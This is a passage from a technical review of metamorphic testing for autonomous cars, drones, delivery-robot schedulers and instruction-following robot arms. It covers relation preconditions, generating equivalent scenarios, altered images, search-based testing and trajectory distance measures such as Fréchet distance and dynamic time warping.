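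The experts who rated AutoMT's relations found similar exceptions. One relation required a car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appeared, which makes no sense if the car is already doing 40. Another required a car to keep its current speed when a green light appeared, so a car waiting at the junction would have to stay there.

The obvious remedy is a better precondition. The night relation could exclude roads whose speed limit depends on the time of day. AutoMT addresses the experts' objections in the same way, by selecting only scenes with cars above the limit for the speed-limit relation and only scenes with moving cars for the green-light relation.

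DeVries and Fredericks, in *Triggering Adaptation via Contextual Metamorphic Relations*, make the precondition a formal part of the relation:

C ⟹ R

The relation R has to hold only in the context C. One example is a ball-shaped toy drone with an infrared light and sensor underneath. When the sensor detects light reflected from below, the drone climbs; otherwise it sinks. During a climb, the reflection should weaken, or at least grow more slowly. During a descent, a reflection should appear within the time the drone needs to come down. Each relation would be wrong in the other mode, so the previous sensor reading determines which one applies.

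These relations compare readings from different moments of a single flight, so the drone can check them while in use. The researchers had experienced a toy drone flying away outdoors. If the climbing relation fails, their modified software makes the drone descend.

Another remedy is to weaken the output relation, for example by requiring a car to go "no faster" instead of "slower", or by allowing a larger tolerance. But the relation can become too weak. AutoMT turned the rule about stopping at a red light into a relation that only required the car to slow down. In one test the car slowed down, which satisfied the relation, but people who watched the clip expected it to stop.

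Those people were among 15 licensed drivers who judged 118 of AutoMT's test pairs. Their verdicts matched the relations in 66.2% of cases. The drivers considered about a third of the violations AutoMT reported to be reasonable driving, and AutoMT missed about two-fifths of the cases they considered unreasonable. The drivers also often disagreed with each other, so their judgement is not a reliable oracle. In one disputed case, the car kept its speed in snow. The drivers thought this was safe in the conditions shown, but AutoMT's developers maintain that a car should, in principle, slow down in snow.

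Preconditions and weaker relations therefore answer the objection when the tester can list the legitimate reasons for behaviour to change. This is realistic for points that Apollo was supposed to discard, but much harder for a busy street. Preconditions also exclude scenes from the test, and weaker relations miss some faults. For many traffic relations, a violation is best treated as a reason to investigate further, because the relation itself may be invalid.

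### When the output is a plan

Relations are on firmer ground when the system's task is to find the best plan, because the meaning of "best" has logical consequences. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) uses one of these consequences to test agents that plan physical tasks. If C(A→B) is the cost of getting from A to B, a detour through B should never be cheaper than the direct plan:

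C(A→B) + C(B→C) ≥ C(A→C)

If the detour has a lower cost than the direct plan, the direct plan was not the best one, and the tester has found a better plan. DeVries and Fredericks argue that, for shortest paths, this kind of relation is more robust than swapping the start and destination. A planner that makes the same mistake in both directions would pass the swapping test.

*Metamorphic Testing of an Autonomous Delivery Robots Scheduler* (Laurent, Arcaini and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of software that Panasonic developed for a fleet of delivery robots in Fujisawa, Japan. The scheduler assigns robots to orders and is designed to maximise the number of deliveries. Checking whether a schedule is optimal is often impractical, so the researchers compared schedules for related situations in a simulator.

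Suppose the scheduler manages 40 deliveries with four robots but only 38 with five, all else being equal. The tester can tell that the second schedule cannot be optimal, even without knowing the true maximum, because leaving the fifth robot idle would have allowed 40 deliveries.

A suboptimal schedule is not always a bug. Schedulers often produce a good plan quickly instead of searching for the best one, and Panasonic may accept losing an occasional delivery. The researchers report that the violations still gave Panasonic's engineers useful insights into the scheduler's behaviour.

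They defined 19 relations and ran more than 900,000 test cases. The relations differed in how well they exposed suboptimal schedules, and most were not redundant, meaning no other relation caught everything they did. In *MET-MAPF*, Zhang and Liu likewise found that different relations exposed different types of violation in software that plans paths for several agents at once.

### How many relations are enough

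If relations expose different faults, a tester needs several, but perhaps not very many. The main evidence comes from Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* They gave students three hours of training in metamorphic testing, then 90 minutes per program to write relations for five small Java programs, the longest of which had 929 lines. The students worked alone and produced a total of 99 distinct valid relations.

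The researchers then planted thousands of faults, one at a time, and compared metamorphic testing with two kinds of random testing. Without an oracle, random testing could detect only crashes. With one, it could detect any wrong output. They measured how much of the gap between the two the relations closed:

(faults found with relations − faults found by crashes alone) / (faults found with an oracle − faults found by crashes alone)

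If crashes reveal 100 faults, an oracle 600 and a set of relations 550, the score is 450/500, or 0.9. Depending on the program, an average of three to six relations chosen at random was enough to reach 0.9, in line with the figure from Chen and colleagues' review. All the relations for a program together scored between 0.96 and 1.18. (Scores above 1 are possible because metamorphic testing also creates new test inputs.)

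Single relations were much less dependable, and a tester with only one could have learned a lot or almost nothing, depending on which it was. Nineteen of the 99 reached 0.9 by themselves, but 14 scored below 0.1.

Liu and colleagues noticed that the least effective sets contained relations that resembled one another. To test whether variety helped, they asked four experienced assessors to group each program's relations by similarity. They then compared sets containing at most one relation from each group to random sets of the same size. Across all programs and assessors, the diverse sets found significantly more faults and gave more consistent results.

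The students' relations also revealed three faults that nobody had planted, two of them in a program for packing items into knapsacks. But the programs had clear specifications, and an experienced person could usually spot an invalid relation in under a minute. A relation for city traffic can take much longer to judge, and whether it is violated also depends on a tolerance. The case for using diverse relations probably still applies to vehicles, since the scheduler and path-planning tests also support it.

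## Generating families of equivalent scenarios

A relation about rotating the world covers infinitely many tests, because the tester can choose any angle. A simulator can run only a sample of them, and for each one it needs exact positions, speeds and weather settings. A program can do most of the sampling and setup once the tester has written the scenario as a list of numbers.

### From a scenario model to runnable tests

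A scenario model lists everything that the tester can set. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving*, write a driving scenario as s = (e, W, A, B, D):

- e is the vehicle under test, with its model, position, direction and speed.
- W is the route, as a set of waypoints.
- A holds conditions that affect the whole scene, such as weather and brightness.
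- B is the set of static objects, each with a type, position and direction.
- D is the set of moving objects, which also have a speed.

They record the other objects' positions relative to the vehicle, so the scene stays arranged around it when its starting point changes.

The tester turns this model into a family of tests in five steps:

1. **Parameters:** fill in the values to make a source scenario.
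2. **Allowed changes:** list the changes that should leave the behaviour the same or alter it in a known way.
3. **Sampling:** choose particular changes, such as twelve angles of rotation.
4. **Validity checks:** discard variants that are impossible or that fall outside the system's intended use.
5. **Execution:** run each variant from a freshly reset simulator and record what the vehicle does.

Listing the allowed changes takes the most judgement. *Validating Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, 2025) describes how testers at the Chinese carmaker NIO built a source scenario first and then wrote 36 candidate relations for it. They checked the candidates against the specification or with the developers, and 31 were accepted.

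Some validity checks are geometric, such as whether two objects overlap. Others concern the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system should work. *AI-Augmented Metamorphic Testing for Comprehensive Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) divides this domain into infrastructure, environment, operating constraints, time and connectivity, and accepts a variant only if it meets every condition. A variant with a snowstorm would be invalid for a car limited to dry roads.

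### A rotated flight

Suppose a drone starts at (0, 0) and has to reach a goal at (100, 0), with an obstacle at (50, 2). Distances are in metres, x points east and y points north. Rotating the scene anticlockwise by an angle θ about the starting point moves every other point as follows:

(x, y) → (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

For 90°, this simplifies to (−y, x). The goal moves to (0, 100) and the obstacle to (−2, 50). In both scenes, the obstacle is 50 metres ahead of the drone and 2 metres to the left of the direct line. If the drone passed through (50, −1) on the first flight, it should pass through (1, 50) on the second. Rotation preserves distances, so a program can check the new scene by measuring them. For example, the obstacle is about 50.04 metres from the start in both scenes.

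If a fault appears only within a 10-degree range of headings, 36 headings spaced 10 degrees apart are certain to include one in that range, whereas a tester would need 107 random headings for a 95% chance. But some faults occur at a single exact heading, such as a division by zero when the obstacle is due north. A random sample would almost never include that heading, so the four compass directions should be added.

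Combining changes multiplies the number of variants. Twelve headings at each of five locations make 60 variants, and mirroring each one makes 120. At two minutes per run, the average in Yousefizadeh and colleagues' driving simulations, 120 variants would take four hours. Running six copies of the simulator in parallel, as they did, would reduce that to 40 minutes. The order of the changes can affect where the scene ends up, but either order produces a valid variant. Shifting the example 500 metres east and then rotating it about the origin puts the drone's start at (0, 500), while rotating first puts it at (500, 0).

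### When mirror images fail

Reflecting the example in the x-axis changes (x, y) to (x, −y) and moves the obstacle to (50, −2), on the drone's right. If the drone passed to the right of the original obstacle, it should pass to the left of this one.

This fails on public roads, where a reflection puts the car on the wrong side, whichever mirror line the tester uses, and reverses the lettering on signs. A second reflection corrects both, because two reflections always amount to a rotation or a shift. For example, reflecting a scene in the x-axis and then the y-axis rotates it by 180 degrees. For a car on a two-way road, the family therefore has 60 members rather than 120.

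Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique propose a related test in which an image generator reverses the direction of the lane, so the planned path should change sign. If the generator reverses only the bend and leaves the traffic on the right, the two paths are not exact opposites, because a car in the right-hand lane turns more tightly on a right-hand bend than on a left-hand one.

Reflections can fail even for a drone in open air. If the obstacle is at (50, 0), directly in the drone's way, the scene is its own mirror image, so the relation requires the path to be its own mirror image too. The only such path goes straight through the obstacle. A drone that always dodges to the right would therefore violate the relation even though it flies well. Placing the obstacle 2 metres off the line avoids this problem, although the drone may still have two almost equally good routes.

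### What has to move together

Two scenarios are truly equivalent only if the tester also transforms everything that the system can sense and everything that acts on it. Here is the rotated example with some wind, sunlight and a second drone:

| Part of the scenario | Source | Rotated by 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | (100, 0) | (0, 100) |
| Obstacle | (50, 2) | (−2, 50) |
| Compass reading at the start | 90° (east) | 0° (north) |
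| Wind | 3 m/s towards the east | 3 m/s towards the north |
| Sun | In the south | In the east |
| Second drone's start | (60, 12) | (−12, 60) |
| Second drone's movement | 1 m/s towards the south | 1 m/s towards the east |

If the tester rotates the scenario but not the wind, a tailwind can become a crosswind that pushes the drone off course. Lindvall and colleagues made the same kind of mistake when they did not rotate the sun, which left the landing pad in shadow.

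Rotating the scenario leaves magnetic north where it is, so the compass reading has to change with the drone's direction. If the simulator kept supplying the old reading of 90°, the software would receive a heading that contradicted its map. But if the tester also rotated magnetic north and the map's axes, the software would receive the same numbers as before, and the test would only repeat the source flight.

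Timing has to match too. If the first drone flies at 5 metres per second, it reaches x = 60 after 12 seconds, as the second drone crosses its path. If the first drone takes off 2 seconds late in one variant, the second drone is 2 metres past the crossing point when the first arrives. One solution is to start the other actors when the first drone leaves the ground, instead of when the program launches.

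Sometimes a tester deliberately leaves part of the scene unchanged. In one NIO test that Zhang describes, the car and a parking slot turned together through angles from 0 to 90 degrees while the road stayed fixed. The car behaved consistently. These scenes are equivalent only if the parking software ignores the road's direction. If the car had failed at 35 degrees, the tester would have had to find out whether its heading or the angle of the road caused the failure.

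Recorded paths may differ slightly even between scenarios that are geometrically equivalent, because computers round coordinates. Rotating a scene by 35 degrees produces coordinates with endless decimals, and the common 32-bit floating-point format stores positions 100 kilometres from the origin only to about the nearest 8 millimetres.

### Exact and approximate equivalence

Rotations and shifts of the whole scene are exact because the vehicle's task stays the same. Many other changes are only approximately equivalent.

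For example, the NIO testers moved the car's starting position by about a metre and left the parking slot where it was. The car parked successfully from 5 metres from the slot's centre along one axis. The parking function failed from 4 metres away along that axis and 1 metre to the side, but succeeded from 6 metres away and 1 metre to the side. The car needs a slightly different path from each position, so the tester can require only that it parks each time.

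They also merged scenarios. In one, the car aborted parking because of its starting position. In another, it aborted because a pole stood in the slot. The software gave the same reason code both times. The merged scenario had both problems, so the car should still have aborted, but it tried to park and hit the pole.

Weather changes are harder to judge because they can change how a car should drive. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) generated road images for 52 conditions, including dusk, autumn and dust storms. They excluded sun-to-snow conversions because a slippery road may require a different steering angle even if its shape is the same.

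This distinction affects how to interpret an outlier. If a drone strays at one heading out of twelve in an exact family, the cause must be the software, the simulator, an incomplete transformation or random variation. A car that drives differently in one kind of weather out of twelve, however, may be right to do so. A tester can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a separate exact family for each kind of weather and comparing rainy runs with other rainy runs.

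### Altered camera images

Much of the work on self-driving cars has used approximate variants, because altering a camera image is easier than rebuilding a scene. An early tool, *DeepTest* (2017), applied transformations to a set of starting images, fed the results to neural networks that steer cars, and exposed thousands of steering errors. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) lists nine of the transformations: changes in brightness and contrast, translation, scaling, shearing, rotation, blurring, fog and rain. DeepTest combined these to maximise neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons that the test images activate.

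Rotating an image differs from rotating the scene because it tilts the horizon, as a tilted camera would. Translating the image moves the lane sideways, which may be a good reason to steer differently. Critics also objected that fog and rain filters could not simulate complex weather. DeepRoad, a 2018 tool, therefore used a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network learns to make images that another cannot distinguish from real ones.

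More recent generators use diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise and can follow a written description. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique used Stable Diffusion XL to alter images from a driving simulator. (A digital twin is a virtual copy of a system and its surroundings.) Their three relations changed the background, added snow or narrowed the lane, and each required the steering network's output to stay the same within a tolerance.

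They then measured how well violations predicted crashes. Violations of the snow relation predicted 141 of the 196 crashes (72%), compared with 108 for the best of the older methods. The snow relation's precision, the share of warnings followed by a crash, was 66%, compared with 37% for that older method.

The precision figures can't be compared fairly because the snow relation was tested on only 480 cases without a crash, and the older method on 2,848. The snow relation caught more crashes, but it also gave false alarms in 15% of its crash-free cases, compared with 6% for the older method. At 15%, it would have produced about 427 false alarms on 2,848 cases, and its precision would have fallen to about 25%.

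It is also debatable whether snow should leave the steering unchanged, given that Baresi and colleagues excluded it for this reason.

### Unrealistic images

An image generator can bend the road, add a junction or introduce distortions that no camera would record. A network that steers differently on such an image may have no fault that matters on a real road.

Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique tried to prevent this by altering the images only lightly and instructing the model to avoid distorted or cartoonish results. Their procedure also checks each image against the operational design domain and replaces any image that fails with a newly generated one. They give no figures for how well the check works.

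Baresi and colleagues compared their check with human judgment. A separate neural network marks the road in the original and the altered image, and a program rejects the altered image if the similarity score for the two road shapes is below 0.9. The researchers showed people 108 pairs of images, half of which had passed the check, and asked whether the road was the same. At least two-thirds of the participants gave the same answer for 87 pairs. Among these, the check had accepted 51 altered images, 3 of which people considered invalid. It had rejected 16 of the 64 that people considered valid.

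The researchers report the three mistakes as 3% of all 87 pairs. About 6% of the accepted images are invalid, which is the more relevant figure for a tester. This rate is still low, but the check covers only the shape of the road, so it would accept an image with a strange sky or a distorted building.

Baresi and colleagues tried three ways of generating the images. The first edited the whole image according to an instruction. The second, called inpainting, kept the original road and repainted everything else. The third repainted the surroundings and then refined the whole image. In a second survey, participants rated the instruction-edited images the least realistic, and these images also exposed the most failures. In the conditions least like its training data, one steering network left the lane 66 times with instruction-edited images and 7 times with inpainted ones.

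In these closed-loop tests, the driving systems steered a simulated car using the altered images. Diffusion models take seconds per image, so the researchers trained faster networks to imitate them. The 108 simulations revealed 600 failures across four driving systems, 20 times as many as the simulator's built-in conditions did. Some of these failures may be reactions to unrealistic images. The researchers also point out that the instruction-edited images differed more from the training data, which could explain the failures. A failure count is therefore weak evidence about a generator unless the tester also knows how realistic its images are.

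### Comparing variants with one another

Most image tests compare an altered image with the original. Sequential metamorphic testing organises relations into sequences or groups, so that one test can use the output of the previous one. Liu, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, used this approach to compare variants with one another, such as light rain with heavy rain or a red car with a blue one. They wrote 75 relations based on 18 patterns and tested three steering networks (Chauffeur, Rambo and Autumn) on 5,615 road images.

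The comparisons show where a network's behaviour begins to change. Compared with its steering on slightly darkened images, Rambo's steering at four increasing levels of darkness violated the relation in 1%, 9%, 30% and 59% of cases. When light rain became heavy, the violation rate was 52% for Rambo and 15% for Autumn.

Changing the colour of the car in front from red to blue produced violations in 36% of cases for Chauffeur, compared with about 5% or less for the other two networks. This is stronger evidence of a fault than the rain results, because heavy rain might justify different steering and a change in the car's colour does not. Changing the colour from red to white produced violations in 22% of cases. Both comparisons start from red, so they can't show whether red or the other colours caused the unusual steering. Comparing white with blue would help.

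All these rates depend on the threshold for counting a violation. Averaged across the relations, Chauffeur's rate was 38% at the strictest threshold, 22% at the intermediate threshold used for the figures above, and 0.4% at the loosest.

Liu and colleagues checked by eye that the images were "reasonably realistic", but gave no criterion. Applying 75 relations to every image would yield about 421,000 comparisons, so it would be hard to judge all the images consistently.

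### Disturbed messages between vehicles

Some cars share what they detect by radio, so a tester can also leave the scene alone and alter the information that a vehicle receives from others. *CooTest* (2024) introduced relations for changes in communication and weather in systems that combine sensor data from several vehicles. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) generates test scenes for such systems directly from existing laser-scanner data.

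*META²V2V* (2026) applies the idea to the driving decisions themselves. It injects four common kinds of disturbance into the messages and checks two relations. Let P be a measure of how well the vehicles drive, and δ the largest acceptable loss. The relations together amount to:

P(perfect messages) ≥ P(disturbed messages) ≥ P(perfect messages) − δ

The left-hand inequality, which the researchers call soundness, requires cars to drive at least as well with perfect information as with disturbed information. The right-hand inequality, robustness, limits how much a disturbance may harm their driving. Soundness is the more unusual requirement. If cars drive better when their messages are wrong, they are probably misusing correct ones. A disturbance could also help by luck, such as by making a car hesitate just before another pulls out.

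The method searches for violations of each relation separately. It found 733% more soundness violations and 133% more robustness violations than random testing. The disturbances still have to resemble those that real radio links produce, although there are no generated images to check.

### Searching for violations

Random sampling wastes many runs on variants that reveal no violations. Yousefizadeh and colleagues designed the CoCoMEGA search method to find violations with fewer simulations. Like Mandrioli and colleagues' genetic programming, it is an evolutionary algorithm that creates new candidates from the most successful ones.

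CoCoMEGA maintains two populations, one of source scenarios and one of perturbations, which are sequences of changes such as adding a pedestrian and switching to night. Each test combines one scenario with one perturbation. If a test produces a violation, the algorithm can try the same scenario with other perturbations and the same perturbation on other scenarios. All the changes in a perturbation come from relations with the same expected result, such as slower driving, so the expected result of combining them is also clear.

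The search needs a fitness function, a score that measures how promising each candidate is. For relations that require the car to slow down by at least 20%, the violation at a given moment is:

follow-up speed − 0.8 × source speed

Suppose the car drives at 10 m/s in the source scenario and 9.5 m/s after a pedestrian appears. It should have slowed to 8 m/s or less, so the violation is 1.5 m/s. CoCoMEGA matches corresponding moments in the two runs and averages the violation over the period when the relation applies, such as while the pedestrian is close. Each scenario or perturbation gets the score of the best test it has been part of. To avoid hundreds of near-copies, the algorithm discards candidates that are very similar to a better one.

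The researchers tested InterFuser, a driving system that combines cameras and LiDAR, in the CARLA simulator. They compared CoCoMEGA with random search and a standard evolutionary algorithm with one population. They gave each method about 200 simulations and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows the average share of the five slow-down relations for which each method found a violation of at least the given size.

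| Minimum violation | CoCoMEGA | Standard evolutionary algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 88% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 78% | 66% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 40% | 22% |

Random search did about as well as CoCoMEGA on mild violations but much worse on severe ones. CoCoMEGA's lead over the standard algorithm is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap at the highest threshold (56 ± 13 and 40 ± 11). Random search produced more diverse tests.

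No method found a violation of the two invariance relations, which required the steering angle to stay within one degree when fog or rain changed. The researchers suggest that InterFuser may handle weather particularly well. CARLA renders all the scenes, so the images lack the distortions of generated ones, but its simulated fog may still differ from real fog.

### The price of searching

A search aimed at violations finds them more often than random sampling would, so its results don't show how common violations are. Suppose a car brakes late in 2% of a scenario's variants. In 200 random variants, a tester would expect about 4 late-braking runs. A search that keeps generating new variants from the late-braking runs might produce 150 in 200, a rate of 75%, even though the rate across all variants is still 2%.

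Outlier detection would then also give the wrong answer, flagging the 50 normal runs because late braking would be the majority behaviour. Discarding near-copies makes the sample more varied but does not restore the original proportions.

A tester can still use both methods in separate steps. The search finds a scenario in which something goes wrong. The tester then builds a new family around it, choosing the headings and positions before any of the new runs, and uses only that family to identify the majority behavior. If the car brakes late at every heading, the problem probably lies in the situation. If it brakes late at only one heading out of twelve, that suggests the direction of travel is the cause.

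Random sampling shows how common a behaviour is among the variants the tester chose to generate, but those variants may occur in very different proportions on real roads.

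## Measuring whether two behaviours agree

If a car brakes late at one heading out of twelve but still arrives every time, a tester who records only whether it arrived will see no difference between the runs. To find the outlier, the tester has to measure when the car brakes.

### What to compare

The simplest thing to compare is the outcome, such as a collision or an arrival, but this leaves out how the vehicle got there.

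Summary numbers, such as flight time, distance flown and minimum clearance (the closest the vehicle comes to an obstacle), add some of this detail. For robot arms, *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) measures how smoothly the arm moves using acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

A tester can misread a summary number by forgetting how it was defined. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers ran a real car with Baidu's Apollo software on a test track, where a dummy pedestrian crossed its path. They measured clearance as the distance between the centres of the car and the dummy. The car hit the dummy in a run with a minimum distance of 2.06 metres, but not in a run with a minimum of 1.58 metres. This is possible because the car's centre was 2.1 metres from its front bumper and 0.95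 metres from its side.

An event sequence lists events in order, such as "slow down, stop, turn left". The tester can compare two sequences by their edit distance, the smallest number of events to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. *Simple Distances for Trajectories via Landmarks* (2018) describes how to turn a path into such a sequence by listing the order in which the path enters and leaves a set of circles on the map. With one circle on each side of an obstacle, the sequence would show which side the drone passed on.

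The most detailed option is to compare whole trajectories, meaning all the positions the vehicle logged during a run. The tester needs a common coordinate system for this and a definition of distance between two paths.

### Returning a path to the source scenario

In the earlier example, a drone passed through (50, −1) in the source scenario and through (1, 50) after the tester rotated the scene 90 degrees anticlockwise. These points are about 71 metres apart on the map, although the drone behaved identically. The tester therefore has to undo the rotation before comparing the flights:

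(x, y) → (x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ)

For 90°, this simplifies to (y, −x), which takes (1, 50) back to (50, −1). The distance between the two flights at this point is then zero.

A tester who made several changes has to undo them in reverse order. A scene that was rotated and then shifted 500 metres east has to be shifted 500 metres west before it is rotated back. For velocities, only the rotation has to be undone, because a shift does not affect them. The clocks should also start at the same event, such as take-off.

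The tester can instead apply the change to the source path and compare the result with the follow-up path in the follow-up's coordinates. Spieker, Belmecheri and colleagues (2024) do this in *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing*, for software that predicts where pedestrians will walk. They mirror or rescale both the input and the source prediction. For rotations, shifts and reflections, the distances are the same whichever path is transformed. With rescaling, a gap of 10 metres becomes 5 metres in a half-size scene, so the tolerance has to shrink in proportion. Returning every path to the source scenario is more convenient when there are many variants, because the tester can then compare any two directly.

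### Three distances between paths

Endpoint distance is the distance between the last positions on two paths. It shows only whether two drones landed in the same place.

The Fréchet distance compares two paths along their whole length. Eiter and Mannila (1994), in *Computing Discrete Fréchet Distance*, explain it with a man walking a dog. The man follows one path and the dog follows the other. Both can change speed, but neither can go backwards. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets them both finish.

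A computer has only a list of logged positions for each path, so it uses a discrete version. Man and dog start at the first points, p₁ and q₁. At each step, one or both of them move on to their next point, until both reach the end. Let d(pᵢ, qⱼ) be the distance between two points, and c(i, j) the shortest leash with which the man can reach pᵢ and the dog qⱼ. Then c(1, 1) = d(p₁, q₁), and for the rest:

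c(i, j) = max[ d(pᵢ, qⱼ), min( c(i−1, j), c(i−1, j−1), c(i, j−1) ) ]

The minimum gives the smallest value among the routes to this pair of points, excluding any that would start before the first point. The maximum raises that value if the new pair is further apart than any earlier pair on that route. A program fills in a table of these values, and the last cell is the discrete Fréchet distance.

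Eiter and Mannila prove that the discrete distance is never smaller than the continuous one, and exceeds it by at most the longest gap between successive points on either path. For a drone that flies at 1 metre per second and logs ten positions a second, the error is therefore at most 10 centimetres.

Dynamic time warping uses the same walk but adds up the leash lengths instead of keeping the longest:

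c(i, j) = d(pᵢ, qⱼ) + min( c(i−1, j), c(i−1, j−1), c(i, j−1) )

The total grows with the number of logged points, so testers often divide it by the number of steps. For example, *A taxonomy for quality in simulation-based development and testing* (2021) converts a total of 10 metres over 2,000 simulation steps into an average of 5 millimetres per step.

The following made-up cases show how the measures differ. Each path is 100 metres long, with a position logged about every metre.

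| Difference between the paths | Endpoint distance | Discrete Fréchet distance | Dynamic time warping, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path runs 1 m to the side throughout | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| One logged position is 10 m to the side | 0 m | 10 m | 0.1 m |
| The paths bulge 5 m to opposite sides | 0 m | about 10 m | about 5 m |

In the second case, the drone may have swerved or its position sensor may have failed briefly. Either way, the Fréchet distance is large, while the average barely shows the deviation. *Barking dogs* (2024) lists sensitivity to outlying points as the drawback of the Fréchet distance, and dependence on the sampling rate as the drawback of dynamic time warping. The Fréchet distance seems the better choice when a brief swerve could cause a crash and the logged positions are reliable.

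Neither measure accounts for time. If one drone hovers for a minute halfway along its route, it logs the same position repeatedly, but the leash doesn't have to get any longer. A tester who cares about delays must also compare durations or use a measure that includes time. The test-track researchers used the Skorokhod metric, in which arriving everywhere 1 second late counts as much as straying by 1 metre.

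### Opposite sides of an obstacle

Suppose a drone has to fly from (0, 0) to (100, 0) with an obstacle at (50, 0) in its way. The tester runs two equivalent scenarios and returns both paths to the source coordinates:

- A: (0, 0), (50, 5), (100, 0)
- B: (0, 0), (50, −5), (100, 0)

The drone passes the obstacle on opposite sides in the two flights. Both flights still end at the same point, so the endpoint distance is zero, and both are about 100.5 metres long with the same clearance.

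If the man and dog move through the three points together, the leash lengths are 0, 10 and 0 metres. Any walk that avoids the 10-metre pair must match one path's middle point with an end of the other, about 50.2 metres away. The discrete Fréchet distance is therefore 10 metres. Dynamic time warping also gives a total of 10 metres, but if the drone logged a position every metre along the same two paths, the total would rise to about 500 metres.

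Whether the difference is a fault depends on what the drone is supposed to do. In open air, with a symmetrical obstacle, neither side is better to pass on. If the specification only requires the drone to avoid the obstacle and reach its destination, both flights satisfy it.

Still, the drone's task was the same in both scenarios, so something other than the layout must have determined which side of the obstacle it passed. A rounding error may have broken a tie, which is harmless. Or the software may have misjudged the obstacle's position at one heading, which could cause a collision in a narrower space. The number 10 does not distinguish between these explanations. On a road, passing a traffic island on the wrong side would be a fault even if the car hit nothing. The side is worth logging as a separate event, so that a change of side isn't confused with a wobbly flight path.

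*Decictor* (2024) gives some idea of how often a different path is also a worse one. This tool starts with scenes in which Apollo took the best path, then adds vehicles and traffic cones in places where they should not obstruct it. To compare the two paths, it divides the map into 2-metre squares and computes:

squares on both paths / squares on at least one path

A result of 0.6 or less counts as a different path. For example, two paths that each cover 50 squares must share at least 38 to count as the same. Across six driving situations, the tool flagged an average of 63.9 paths per repetition of the experiment. The researchers examined these and unanimously judged the new path worse in 38.7 cases, or 61%. When the car was following a lane, every flagged path was worse, but in another situation only 1.1 out of 5.8 were. The 61% is a cautious figure because it required unanimity, although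 the judges had also developed the tool.

### Robots that follow instructions

The most detailed test of trajectory comparison so far used robot arms. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, Pablo Valle and colleagues tested vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers usually evaluate these models with a task check, a program that uses the positions of objects to determine whether the robot did what it was told. A clumsy or dangerous movement can pass this check if the object ends up in the right place.

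Let δ be the tolerance. Valle and colleagues defined five relations, comparing the paths of the robot's gripper by Fréchet distance:

- **Synonym:** after "pick the apple" becomes "grab the apple", the paths should differ by no more than δ.
- **Extra objects:** the same limit applies after the tester adds objects at least 10 centimetres from the target.
- **Brightness:** the same limit applies after a small change in lighting.
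- **Negation:** after "pick the apple" becomes "don't pick the apple", the paths should differ by at least δ.
- **Relocation:** after the target moves by a distance D, the paths should differ by at least αD and at most βD.

With α = 0.5 and β = 2, for instance, moving a can 10 centimetres should change the path by between 5 and 20 centimetres. (These values are only an illustration, as the paper does not give any.)

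The researchers tested five models: OpenVLA, π₀, SpatialVLA, GR00T-N1.5 and EO-1. The models controlled two robots in a simulator on four tasks. One robot picked up objects or moved one object near another, and the other put objects on or in other objects. The researchers kept only the 1,864 source cases that passed the task check and applied the five relations to each, which gave 9,320 follow-up cases.

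They used tolerances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres and ran the task check on every follow-up case. The table shows how the two methods overlapped.

| Tolerance | Violations (share of pairs) | Violation and failed task | Violation only | Failed task only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 7,182 (77%) | 3,655 | 3,527 | 640 |
| 0.2 m | 4,510 (48%) | 2,519 | 1,991 | 1,776 |
| 0.3 m | 2,300 (25%) | 1,418 | 882 | 2,877 |

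The paper prints 8,882 in the last row, which must be a misprint, because the figures add up to the stated total of 5,177 only if this one is 882.

At the middle tolerance, the relations flagged 1,991 cases that had passed the task check. However, 640 robots failed the task without violating a relation, even at the strictest tolerance. One plausible reason is that 10 centimetres is a large tolerance for a gripper. The pick-up task requires a lift of only 2 centimetres, so a robot can follow almost the same path as before and still miss the object.

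The negation cases may also distort the overlap. In one example on the study's project page, a robot was told to avoid moving a can near another can, but it moved the can anyway and passed the task check. The check apparently still tested for the original goal. If so, it would have failed a robot that correctly did nothing, and some of the "failed task only" cases may be ones where the robot followed the instruction.

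Two experts watched videos of 192 failures, half from each method, and described what went wrong in each. The researchers grouped the descriptions into problems of manipulation, motion, and planning and reasoning. Failures that only the task check caught were mostly unfinished tasks or actions in the wrong order. The relations more often exposed needlessly long paths, jerky corrections and collisions. For example, several models made unnecessary detours when the researchers added irrelevant objects. The researchers chose the sample to cover many models, tasks and relations, so it is better evidence of which failures occur than of how common they are.

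The extra-objects relation had the highest violation rate in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, even at the loosest tolerance.

### Tolerances taken from the results

The violation rates of 77%, 48% and 25% depend on how Valle and colleagues chose the tolerances, so they don't measure how often these robots misbehave. They chose 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres after a preliminary analysis of the distances between source and follow-up paths, and these values lay near the 20th percentile, the median and the 80th percentile. About 80% of distances are above the 20th percentile, half are above the median and 20% are above the 80th percentile, whatever the robot does. A much better robot would have had smaller distances, but the same procedure would have given it smaller tolerances and a similar share of violations.

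The match is not exact, partly because some relations do not set a simple upper limit. For negation, a larger δ is stricter, and the paper does not explain how its three levels apply there. The researchers also inspected the differences by hand and adjusted the thresholds with domain experts, so they did not rely on the percentiles alone.

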